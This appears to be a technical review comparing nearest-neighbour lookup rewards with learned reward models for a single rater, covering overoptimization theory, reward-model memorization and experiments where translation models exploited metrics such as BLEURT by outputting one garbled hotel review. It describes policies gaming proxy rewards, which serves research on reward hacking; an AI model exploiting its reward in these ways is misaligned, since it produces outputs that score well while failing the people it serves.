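Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, compared retrained language models with reward models trained on frozen embeddings, which lookup also uses. Each was trained on 500 to 10,000 comparisons, and one rater could cover at least part of that range. When labels were few or very noisy, the models on frozen embeddings matched or beat the retrained ones. They also kept up on harmlessness in general. On helpfulness, a retrained Gemma 2B, which has two billion parameters, did better and gained more from extra or cleaner labels.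 So a frozen encoder may do about as well as a retrained model at first but fall behind as the rater's record grows.

In *Reusing Embeddings*, averaging ten separately trained models improved the results, particularly for LightGBM, but it helped less when only about 5% of the labels were wrong. Averaging over several neighbours should help lookup for the same reason, if the neighbours are relevant to the rater's preference.

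### Similar topics are not similar preferences

Sentence encoders place texts mostly by subject. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about mortgages, one clear and one confusing. The nearest stored cases for both will probably be other answers about mortgages, and often the same ones.

Suppose both answers have the same five neighbours:

| Label of stored case | Similarity to clear answer | Similarity to confusing answer |
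|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The clear answer is closest to a response that won and the confusing answer to one that lost, yet their cosine-weighted scores are 0.61 and 0.59. Replacing one neighbour with another that has the opposite label would change either score by about 0.2, more than ten times the gap. The ranking of answers to the same prompt can therefore depend mostly on which cases happen to be among the top five. A narrower kernel would widen the gap but also put more weight on one or two noisy labels.

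A learned reward model has an advantage over lookup in predicting a rater's choices. When both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. Training therefore teaches the model to find differences between the answers, whereas an off-the-shelf encoder has no information about which differences matter to the rater.

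Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, studied the same problem in assistants that search a user's past messages. In one of their examples, a user asks for a recommendation. The messages most similar to the request are general reflections on creativity, while the useful one mentions a recent interest in recording nature sounds. They measure the usefulness of a past message $c$ for a question $q$ by how much it raises a language model's probability of the correct answer $a$:

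$$\log p(a\mid q,c)-\log p(a\mid q)$$

This quantity is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, a standard measure of the strength of evidence. Computing it requires the correct answer, so Qin and colleagues used it to label training data for a model that selects messages without knowing the answer. When they based the labels on embedding similarity instead, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 68.6% on a benchmark where the system must infer preferences that users never state. The average over four benchmarks fell by only 2.4 points, and on one of them the similarity labels did slightly better.

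They also compared the two methods of selecting messages without extra training. Embedding similarity led to 62.4% correct answers on average, and the Bayes factor to only 66.1%, even though it used the correct answer to choose the messages. Topical similarity is thus an imperfect but somewhat useful guide to preferences. These tests were multiple-choice questions about users, so the size of the gap may differ when scoring responses.

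Relevance is hard to judge partly because a recorded choice omits the reason for it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the judgments of 32 trained annotators from one to eight of their earlier judgments. The possible answers were the first response, the second, or neutral. Without examples, the models were right 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. Examples of the annotator's own choices raised this to 48.9% and 50.1%, averaged over the numbers of examples tested. Adding the annotator's spoken explanations raised it to 50.5% and 53.7%.

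Examples from the annotator being predicted helped more than examples from someone else, by 2.8 and 4.4 points across all the versions tested. But accuracy levelled off after about four examples, and on average the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. He et al. drew the examples at random, so retrieving similar ones might work better. Eight examples are also far fewer than the hundreds of cases that lookup could search. Still, a person's choices alone may reveal less about their individual taste than one would hope.

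For a new rater, the obvious alternative to lookup is a generic reward model fitted to other people's choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that such models, with no information about the user, picked the response that suited a particular user in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Many personal preferences overlap with common ones, such as clear structure and constructive advice. Lookup on one rater's record would have to beat 70% to 75% to be worth using on accuracy alone, and no published result appears to show that it does.

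### What learned reward models memorize

Learned reward models also store details of individual comparisons, although less explicitly than a lookup table. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same model on 25 subsets of the data, with each comparison included in 20 of them. They defined memorization as the difference between the model's average probability of the correct choice when trained with that comparison and when trained without it. If the probability is 0.9 with it and 0.4 without it, memorization is 0.5.

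The experiments used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and two collections of human preferences, PRISM (about 58,000 comparisons) and Community (about 137,000). A scaled-down run with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

The strength of the human preference was one of the best predictors of memorization, although one might expect a reward model to learn general rules and memorize the difficult exceptions. When a comparison had a clear winner, the models gave that winner a very high probability if the comparison was in the training data, but identified it much less reliably otherwise. The Bradley-Terry loss may encourage this by rewarding ever wider gaps between the scores of the two responses. In PRISM, the training loss also used the raters' numerical scores, which could explain part of the effect, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the loss did not use them.

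The models also learned artifacts of how researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which language model had written the response. In Community, memorization was high for a group of less-educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this.

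The shortcuts that the models applied to new responses matter more for optimization. The models tended to favour responses that were longer, more complex or more compliant with the request, even where this was inappropriate. A policy could exploit the preference for length by making every answer longer. The models got exceptions right mainly by memorizing them. In PRISM, the winning response in the most heavily memorized comparisons was often very short, sometimes a single word.

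Suppose a rater usually prefers long explanations but, for a question about the capital of Australia, chose "Canberra" over a paragraph. A reward model may memorize that choice and still favour long answers to other questions about capitals. Lookup would apply the choice to similar questions, so a one-word answer about another capital could get a high score. Matching by topic helps here because the rater's preference for brevity depends on the type of question.

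Lookup can still inherit shortcuts from the record. If long answers usually won, most cases with high labels will be long, and an encoder that picks up length or writing style will place new long answers near them. With lookup, though, making an answer longer cannot raise its score above the highest label. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test lookup, so how often it would follow the same shortcuts is unknown.

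The results are associations, so they don't prove what causes memorization. Each comparison was held out only five times, so the individual estimates are noisy. Both datasets combine choices from many people, and a reward model fitted to one rater might memorize different things.

### Does accuracy predict behaviour under optimization?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons kept out of the training data, but this test can lead them to choose the wrong score. In the earlier example where responses differ only in detail, the linear fit ranks every pair between $z=0$ and $z=2$ correctly. Nearest-neighbour lookup ties on three-eighths of random pairs from that range, so its accuracy is 81% if it breaks ties at random. A developer would naturally choose the linear fit, but lookup gave the higher true reward in that example once the policy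 could reach $z=6$.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how often accuracy is misleading in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, with a different fraction of the labels flipped for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible gain in gold reward that a policy achieved when optimized against the proxy.

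The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. So accuracy is informative, though less so for reinforcement learning, and proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. These reward models differed only in their training labels. Lookup and a learned reward model behave very differently away from the data, so accuracy could be an even poorer guide for comparing them.

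The choice of test pairs also matters. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n on pairs with a middling and a poor response, and for PPO on pairs with a very good and a middling response. A lookup score with many ties at the top could do well on the easier pairs but still fail to separate good responses from excellent ones. Wen and colleagues found that testing more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor, even with the same total number of responses or the same annotation budget.

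Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimized policies. They recommend many comparisons per test, responses from various models, and pairs that differ as little as possible except in correctness. Such pairs would be hard for lookup, because an off-the-shelf encoder may give both responses almost the same embedding.

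## How far can a fixed record of choices be pushed?

A few hundred choices contain limited information about a rater. Selecting responses more strongly by a score computed from those choices eventually stops improving the responses and may make them worse. Experiments with learned reward models have shown quality rising and then falling in this way, and a recent theorem bounds the gain from any score, including a nearest-neighbour lookup score.

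### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements, using a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of the rater. The reward models they trained as proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let $R$ be the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Two formulas fit the results well:

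$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$, and returns to zero at twice that $d$, which is four times the KL divergence. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, for example, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or best-of-1,400, and the gain returns to zero at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

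Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge" (gold score 0.48), best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole (0.55).

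More data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. This is discouraging for a single rater, who may never make 2,000 choices. The threshold may be lower for today's models, though, and the researchers report that some of their other results contradicted the finding that larger models need just as much data.

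They also estimated that the final gain increases by $b\,d\log r$ if the rater judges fresh responses in each of $r$ rounds of reinforcement learning and $a$ and $b$ stay the same. A developer who uses a fixed record misses this extra gain, whichever score they compute from it.

The same decline occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on recorded comparisons. They used GPT-4's judgments of summaries in place of the gold score. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The reinforcement learning formula fitted this pattern well, but a parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well. With loose KL limits, most policies peaked after only a quarter of the data.

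### A limit on every score

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much true reward can be gained from a given number of comparisons. In their model, each response in a large pool of possible responses has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. (This $\sigma$ is unrelated to the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula.) For a given prompt, each response is suitable with probability $p$. The rater compares $M$ pairs, which are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt.

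The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. An optimized policy can use the record in any way it likes, as long as its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$ nats. Its gain $\Delta$ over $\mu$ then satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain once by pressure and once by data. For pressure, it uses a standard inequality: for any function $f$, the average of $f$ under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the starting policy. Taking $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the true reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number, gives

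$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The record contains no information about any other response, so choosing an unrecorded one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, which a similar calculation shows is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

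For a rater who has made 500 choices, the data limit is about $3.7\sigma$ if every response suits every prompt ($p=1$), and about $2.2\sigma$ if only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt.

| $M$ | $p$ | Largest possible gain | Pressure at which data becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | $3.7\sigma$ | 6.9 nats (best-of-2,700) |
| 500 | 0.01 | $2.2\sigma$ | 2.4 nats (best-of-29) |
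| 1,000 | 1 | $3.9\sigma$ | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | $5.4\sigma$ | 14.5 nats |

More choices raise the limit very slowly. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL budget grow like $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of choices. This is hard to apply because $p$ is a stylized measure of how well choices on some prompts carry over to others. With 500 choices, the rule gives a budget of 6.2 nats for $p=1$ and 1.6 nats for $p=0.01$.

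The bound applies to both lookup and learned reward models, because the proof makes no assumption about how the policy uses the record. The proof does assume that the record is the only source of information about the rewards, so the bound doesn't cover a reward model that a developer first trained on other people's choices and then adapted to this rater.

### A ranked table comes close to the limit

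Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of the bound. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair. With $M = 500$ choices, that means 31 responses and 465 comparisons, which are enough for a complete ranking. Given a prompt, the policy returns the highest-ranked response that suits it. To stay within a KL budget of $K$ nats, the policy draws a random group of at most $e^K$ suitable responses from the table and returns the best of the group.

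If the rater sometimes makes mistakes, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won, which is also the usual label for a stored case. The loss from mistakes disappears as the table grows, so a table with no trained parameters can achieve the best possible rate of growth, although the constants matter for small records. With $p=1$, the best of 31 responses averages about $2.1\sigma$, well below the limit of $3.7\sigma$.

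This table is a lookup score restricted to exact matches. This is a serious restriction because the starting policy in the proof also chooses from the stored responses whenever one suits the prompt, whereas a language model writes new responses that almost never match a stored one exactly.

The choice of pairs also matters a great deal. If the rater compares 500 separate pairs, each of 1,000 responses appears only once, and the record contains 500 winners with no way to tell which are best. A response that beat one random opponent is on average $0.56\sigma$ better than the mean, so no policy can gain more than that in this model, even with a million such pairs. Comparing the same 31 responses repeatedly gains more than three times as much. For lookup, however, 31 stored cases would leave most of the embedding space empty, so a developer has to balance label quality against coverage.

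### What happened with real reward models

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, with 300 separate pairs of responses for each. The team increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-$n$ for various values of $n$, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

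For the smallest proxy without label noise, a formula of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted those peaks with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt M$ or $M$ fitted much worse, with $R^2$ of 0.803 and 0.571. But $\log M$ reached 0.990, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two functions have similar shapes over this range, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ only rises from 2.5 to 3.6. For the larger proxies without label noise, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

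The pattern held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels, and when a method that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty replaced best-of-n. It also held even though the theorem assumes that the gold scores for each prompt are normally distributed, and these were somewhat skewed.

This is good evidence that the best achievable reward grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, but weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. The fitted formula has two free constants, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve and not the height of the limit. More importantly, the test prompts and responses were all new. If rewards were independent, the record would contain no information about any of them and the gain would be zero. The proxies did well because they had learned patterns that old and new responses share.

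The experiment also gives little indication of what a single rater could expect. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons on two prompts, but one person's choices would probably cover many more prompts. All the proxies were learned reward models, so it's unclear whether lookup would improve at the same rate.

### Where a learned model can get ahead

Because the bound assumes independent rewards, a learned reward model can beat it only by using structure that responses share. Suppose the true reward depends on a single feature, normally distributed across responses, and the only unknown is whether the rater likes or dislikes it. One error-free comparison is enough to determine this. A linear reward model then ranks every response correctly, and best-of-1,000 gains about $3.2\sigma$. With independent rewards, the bound for one comparison is only $1.5\sigma$.

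Lookup benefits less from the same structure. With $k=1$, it scores every response closer to the winner than to the loser as 1, and the rest as 0. Best-of-n then picks at random from the winner's side and gains about $0.85\sigma$ on average. The reward model is better only as long as the rater's taste keeps following the trend, the same condition that decided the worked example with the detail scale.

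The theorem also gives the best possible proxy for independent rewards, which is the expected true reward of each response given the record. A response the rater has never judged gets the average value, $\mu$. A policy's average score under this proxy always equals its average true reward, so more pressure can't make the responses worse.

Plain lookup gives an unseen response its neighbours' labels, however distant those neighbours are. If rewards were independent across responses, best-of-n on a lookup score could raise the score to 1 while the true reward stayed at the average. In practice, close neighbours are presumably informative and distant ones are not. A better lookup score would therefore move towards the average label as the nearest cases get farther away. One simple way is to add the average label as an extra neighbour with a small fixed weight.

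### Lucky neighbours and the choice of $k$

Even close neighbours can mislead, because their labels are noisy and optimization selects the highest score. If the labels of 1,000 stored cases were all coin flips, every response would really be worth 0.5. Among 200 groups of five neighbours, about six would contain five wins by luck, and best-of-n would select responses from those groups, with a score of 1. With 50 groups of 20, the luckiest group would typically score about 0.75, and with ten groups of 100, about 0.58.

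Here luck only inflates the score, but it can also hide better responses. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases lie in regions where the rater's chance of choosing a response is 0.7, and that the chance is 0.5 elsewhere. With groups of five cases, about three or four of the 20 groups from the better regions have perfect scores, and so do five or six of the 180 others. A random pick from the top scorers therefore comes from a better region only about 37% of the time. With groups of 20 cases, the top group comes from a better region about 80% of the time.

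Averaging over a larger group of neighbours reduces noise, but it can also mix good cases with ordinary ones. If the good cases came in clusters of five, a group of 20 around one cluster would have a true average of only 0.55, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5.

Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, put both effects into one formula. With $N$ stored cases and equal weights, they compare the highest lookup score among the stored cases with the highest expected label anywhere in the region the data come from. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between the two is at most

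$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(6N/\delta)}{2k}}+2\omega\left(\frac{2k}{N}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The left term is the noise and the right term is the blur. The constants $\omega$ and $\lambda$ describe how smoothly the expected label varies. In an easy case with $\omega=\lambda=1$, 1,000 stored cases and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives:

| $k$ | Noise | Blur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
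| 45 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

So even the best choice of $k$ only guarantees an error below 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the cases fill a ten-dimensional space and the expected label changes at a limited rate with distance, $\lambda$ falls to 0.1. The blur at $k=45$ is then about 1.6, which is more than the whole scale, so the guarantee is useless. Such guarantees are usually pessimistic, and lookup may do much better in practice. Do and colleagues' system worked best with only five neighbours, though its labels were probably less noisy than one rater's wins and losses.

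A policy can also search beyond the stored cases, so a developer needs a guarantee that holds for every response at once. Jiang (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, proves one for the whole region that the data cover. With equal weights, lookup can return at most one score for each possible set of $k$ neighbours, and in $D$ dimensions there are at most $D\,N^D$ such sets. Searching through all of them increases the noise term only to about $\sqrt{D\log N/k}$, which limits how much a policy can gain from chance errors in the scores, however hard it is optimized.

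The difficulty is the amount of data needed. If the true reward changes at a limited rate with distance, halving the worst error takes about $2^{D+2}$ times as many cases, or 4,096 times as many in ten dimensions. Here $D$ is the dimension of the surface the data lie on, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates in the embedding. But the theorem also requires tens of thousands of neighbours, even in one dimension, so it gives no formal guarantee for one rater's record. It also doesn't cover responses outside the region where the data lie.

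### What a bounded score changes

A learned reward model's scores have no fixed range, unlike those from lookup, so occasional very large errors can make its average score almost meaningless. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can't limit the effect of such errors. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. When the true reward is light-tailed, meaning that its extremes are much rarer, such a policy is no better than the starting one.

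Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of response by 1,000 points, and the starting policy produces it once in a million tries. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises its average proxy score by 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08 nats. The true reward hardly changes. With a lookup score between 0 and 1, the same shift could raise the average by at most 0.01, so optimization would favour it only weakly.

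It isn't clear that current reward models have heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

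Optimization can still be useful when tails are heavy. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, a 2026 analysis of tasks with checkable answers, finds that best-of-n can keep improving if correct responses dominate the upper tail of the scores.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Gao's reward models still overoptimized, most likely because their errors were not independent. In one example, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses with a true reward below −1 or above 1, but has random errors with standard deviation 2 for those in between. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. Yet the highest proxy scores belong almost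 entirely to responses in the middle range with large errors, so the average true reward returns to zero under extreme selection.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, likewise finds that optimization can be harmful when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) introduced the distinction between a "strong" Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the proxy harms the true goal, and a "weak" one, in which it is merely useless. A bounded score removes the enormous errors, but not errors that depend on the quality of the response.

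Bounding a score can also hide how bad an outcome is. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that has no incentive to take huge losses into account because its reward is clipped. Lookup has the same weakness, since a response that a rater mildly dislikes and one that horrifies them can both lose their only comparison and get a label of 0. A policy that produces the horrifying response one time in a hundred would lose at most 0.01 in average score.

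Best-of-n can also overoptimize a bounded score. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) assume that the proxy and the true reward both stay within a fixed range. They define the proxy's error $\varepsilon$ as how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two ordinary responses is better. Best-of-n can make any response up to $n$ times as likely, so the possible damage grows roughly in proportion to $n\varepsilon$. With an error of 1%, their bound guarantees nothing by $n=100$. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 study of best-of-n, found that accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose and then fell as $n$ increased.

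Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the responses, such as the best 5%, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With 5%, no response can become much more than 20 times as likely as it was under the policy, however many responses the policy draws. They prove that the guarantee no longer gets worse as $n$ grows, and that with a well-chosen fraction the method is close to optimal for the share of comparisons won.

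A lookup score with many ties does this automatically. In the earlier plateau example, one in twenty of the starting policy's responses shared the top lookup score. If a fifth of those, or 1% of all responses, are bad, best-of-$n$ with random tie-breaking returns a bad response at most 20% of the time, however large $n$ is. If a learned reward model scored the same bad responses above everything else, best-of-1,000 would return one almost every time. Developers can also apply the top-fraction rule to a learned reward model and choose the fraction themselves. With lookup, the fraction depends on how many responses tie.

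## What happened when models were trained against matching scores?

Among published training rewards, the one in *RLNVR* (2025) appears to be the closest to a lookup score. Its system, Walter, writes posts and keeps a record of how well earlier posts did. A new post $y$ earns

$$R(y)=\max_{y'\in\mathcal{H}}\ \mathrm{sim}(y,y')\,w(y')$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of earlier posts, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, and $w(y')$ is the success of an earlier post, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The earlier posts are stored cases, and their success is the label.

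Unlike plain lookup, this reward shrinks as a post moves away from everything in the record, because it isn't divided by the similarities. But it is mostly unaffected by similarity to failures. Suppose a new post copies the least successful post in the record and has a similarity of 0.6 to the most successful one. Lookup with $k=1$ gives it 0, while this formula gives it at least 0.6. The formula also doesn't depend on the prompt, so a copy of the most successful post gets the maximum reward of 1 whatever the request was. A policy trained hard on this reward alone would probably end up repeatedly writing the same post.

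That prediction comes from the formula. No published experiment appears to have tracked quality as a policy was trained harder against a lookup score. Do and colleagues used a lookup score only to choose between candidates from an existing model. The closest experiments use *matching scores*, which measure how similar a response is to a reference answer.

### How matching differs from lookup

A matching score is the similarity between a response and a reference answer, which a person or another model wrote in advance for the same prompt. The reference answer resembles a single stored case with a label of 1. With only that case, a lookup score would be 1 for every response, because lookup uses similarity only to weight the labels. A matching score keeps rising as the response gets closer to the reference.

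Matching is safer than lookup in one respect. Under most matching scores, no response scores higher than an exact copy of the reference, so if the reference is good, at least one top-scoring response is good. Lookup relies on labels from other prompts, and it can give its top score to a whole region of responses that nobody has judged.

A matching score has no stored examples of bad responses. If the reference answer recommends 5 mg of a drug, a response that recommends 50 mg in otherwise identical words will match it almost perfectly. A nearest-neighbour score could in principle have that mistake among its stored examples, with a label of 0.

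Reference answers also contain much more information than preference choices. A rater who picks one of two mediocre answers hasn't shown what a good answer looks like. Success with matching scores therefore supports only part of the case for nearest-neighbour lookup, which is that similarity to stored text is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model.

### Translation models trained on one metric

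The most direct comparison is from machine translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) further trained ordinary translation models to raise one automatic metric and tracked the others. For each sentence, the model produced 12 candidate translations, and training moved probability towards the candidates with better scores. The researchers then examined the model when the chosen metric peaked.

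BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. BERTScore compares the two texts word by word, using embeddings from a pretrained network. BLEURT and COMET are networks trained to predict human ratings, so they are the closest to a learned reward model. BARTScore is based on the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and involves no ratings.

These were the changes for English to German:

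| Metric optimized | Its own change | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means the metric went from positive to negative. A 100% fall in BLEU means almost no word sequences matched any more. Because the metrics have different zero points, a 435% fall in COMET isn't necessarily worse than that.

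Optimizing BLEURT broke the translation model. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. It produced a nearly identical version for another 386, so the two made up more than a third of the output. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. The policy had found a response that scored well whatever the reference was, which is a clear case of overoptimization.

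Yan and colleagues trace the review to the training data. The translation corpus contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT penalized such sentences less because its own training data came partly from translation corpora.

BERTScore fell below zero when the BLEURT-trained model started producing hotel reviews, so it would have penalized them. Training a model directly on BERTScore left the other metrics stable or slightly higher. This would be expected if similarity to a stored text is harder to exploit than a learned rating.

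### Was BERTScore robust or just hard to raise?

BERTScore had little room to rise because the starting models had already learned to reproduce reference translations, which is close to what BERTScore measures. On English to German, BERTScore peaked after 100 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. The two policies therefore came under very different amounts of optimization pressure, and the experiment doesn't show how a 15% gain in BERTScore would have affected translation quality.

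The early peak is still mildly encouraging, since a policy that had found an exploit would have kept improving its score. But the search was fairly narrow. The 12 candidates came from beam search, which looks for the most probable translations, and these often differ only slightly. A method that explored more widely might have found translations that BERTScore overrates.

The damage from BLEURT also varied a lot between languages. Yan and colleagues tested six directions:

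| Direction | Change in BLEURT when optimized | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |

Training against BLEURT did little harm in the three directions into English, where BLEURT scores also rose by less than 2%. Training against BERTScore raised that score by less than 1% in every direction, and BLEU never fell by more than 2%. Some of the difference between the two metrics' results may therefore reflect how much each score rose.

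COMET, a learned metric, is the best evidence against a simple division between learned and matching scores. It rose by 13% on English to German and 16% on Chinese to English without a collapse. BLEU fell by 3% to 15% across the six directions, but this could simply mean that the translations used different words from the reference. UniTE, another metric trained on human ratings, improved in all six, but this is limited support because UniTE and COMET start from the same pretrained network and may have the same blind spots.

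BARTScore shows that a metric can be exploited even if it wasn't fitted to human ratings. Training against it collapsed in five of the six translation directions, and on German to English the most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times. With a variant of BARTScore that measures how probable the reference is given the translation, the model learned a suffix that it could attach even to a correct translation without lowering the score.

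No person rated the translations in these comparisons, so the other metrics served as a substitute for the true reward. Yan and colleagues point out that a flaw common to all the metrics would have gone unnoticed. BERTScore and BLEURT are both built on a network called BERT, and their scores were strongly correlated even in the translation directions where BLEURT went wrong.

Combining metrics prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the model's output, which is higher when the sentences are more varied. When they optimized BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.6 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. When they optimized BLEURT and BERTScore together, it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so nearly every translation was different. Pairing BLEURT with COMET worked just as well, so a second score with different weaknesses was enough,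 even if it was also learned. This suggests using lookup and a reward model together for a single rater, although nobody seems to have tested that pair in this way.

### Word overlap as a reward for chatbots

The translation models were small by today's standards and did only one task. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU as a reward for training general chatbots. One would expect it to do badly there, because a question can have many good answers that share few words.

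They first checked how often BLEU agreed with people's choices in about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using references written by other language models. With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with 74.2% of the choices. Two learned reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, agreed with 76.7% and 77.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one.) Always choosing the longer response matched 65.1% of the choices.

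BLEU did this well only with good references. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72%, but one from a very small model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length.

For training, Chang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, eight in this case, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. They made one pass through 5,000 prompts, with either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. A language model then graded the results on four benchmarks, with these averages:

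| Starting model | Before training | BLEU reward | Learned reward model | Direct imitation of the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

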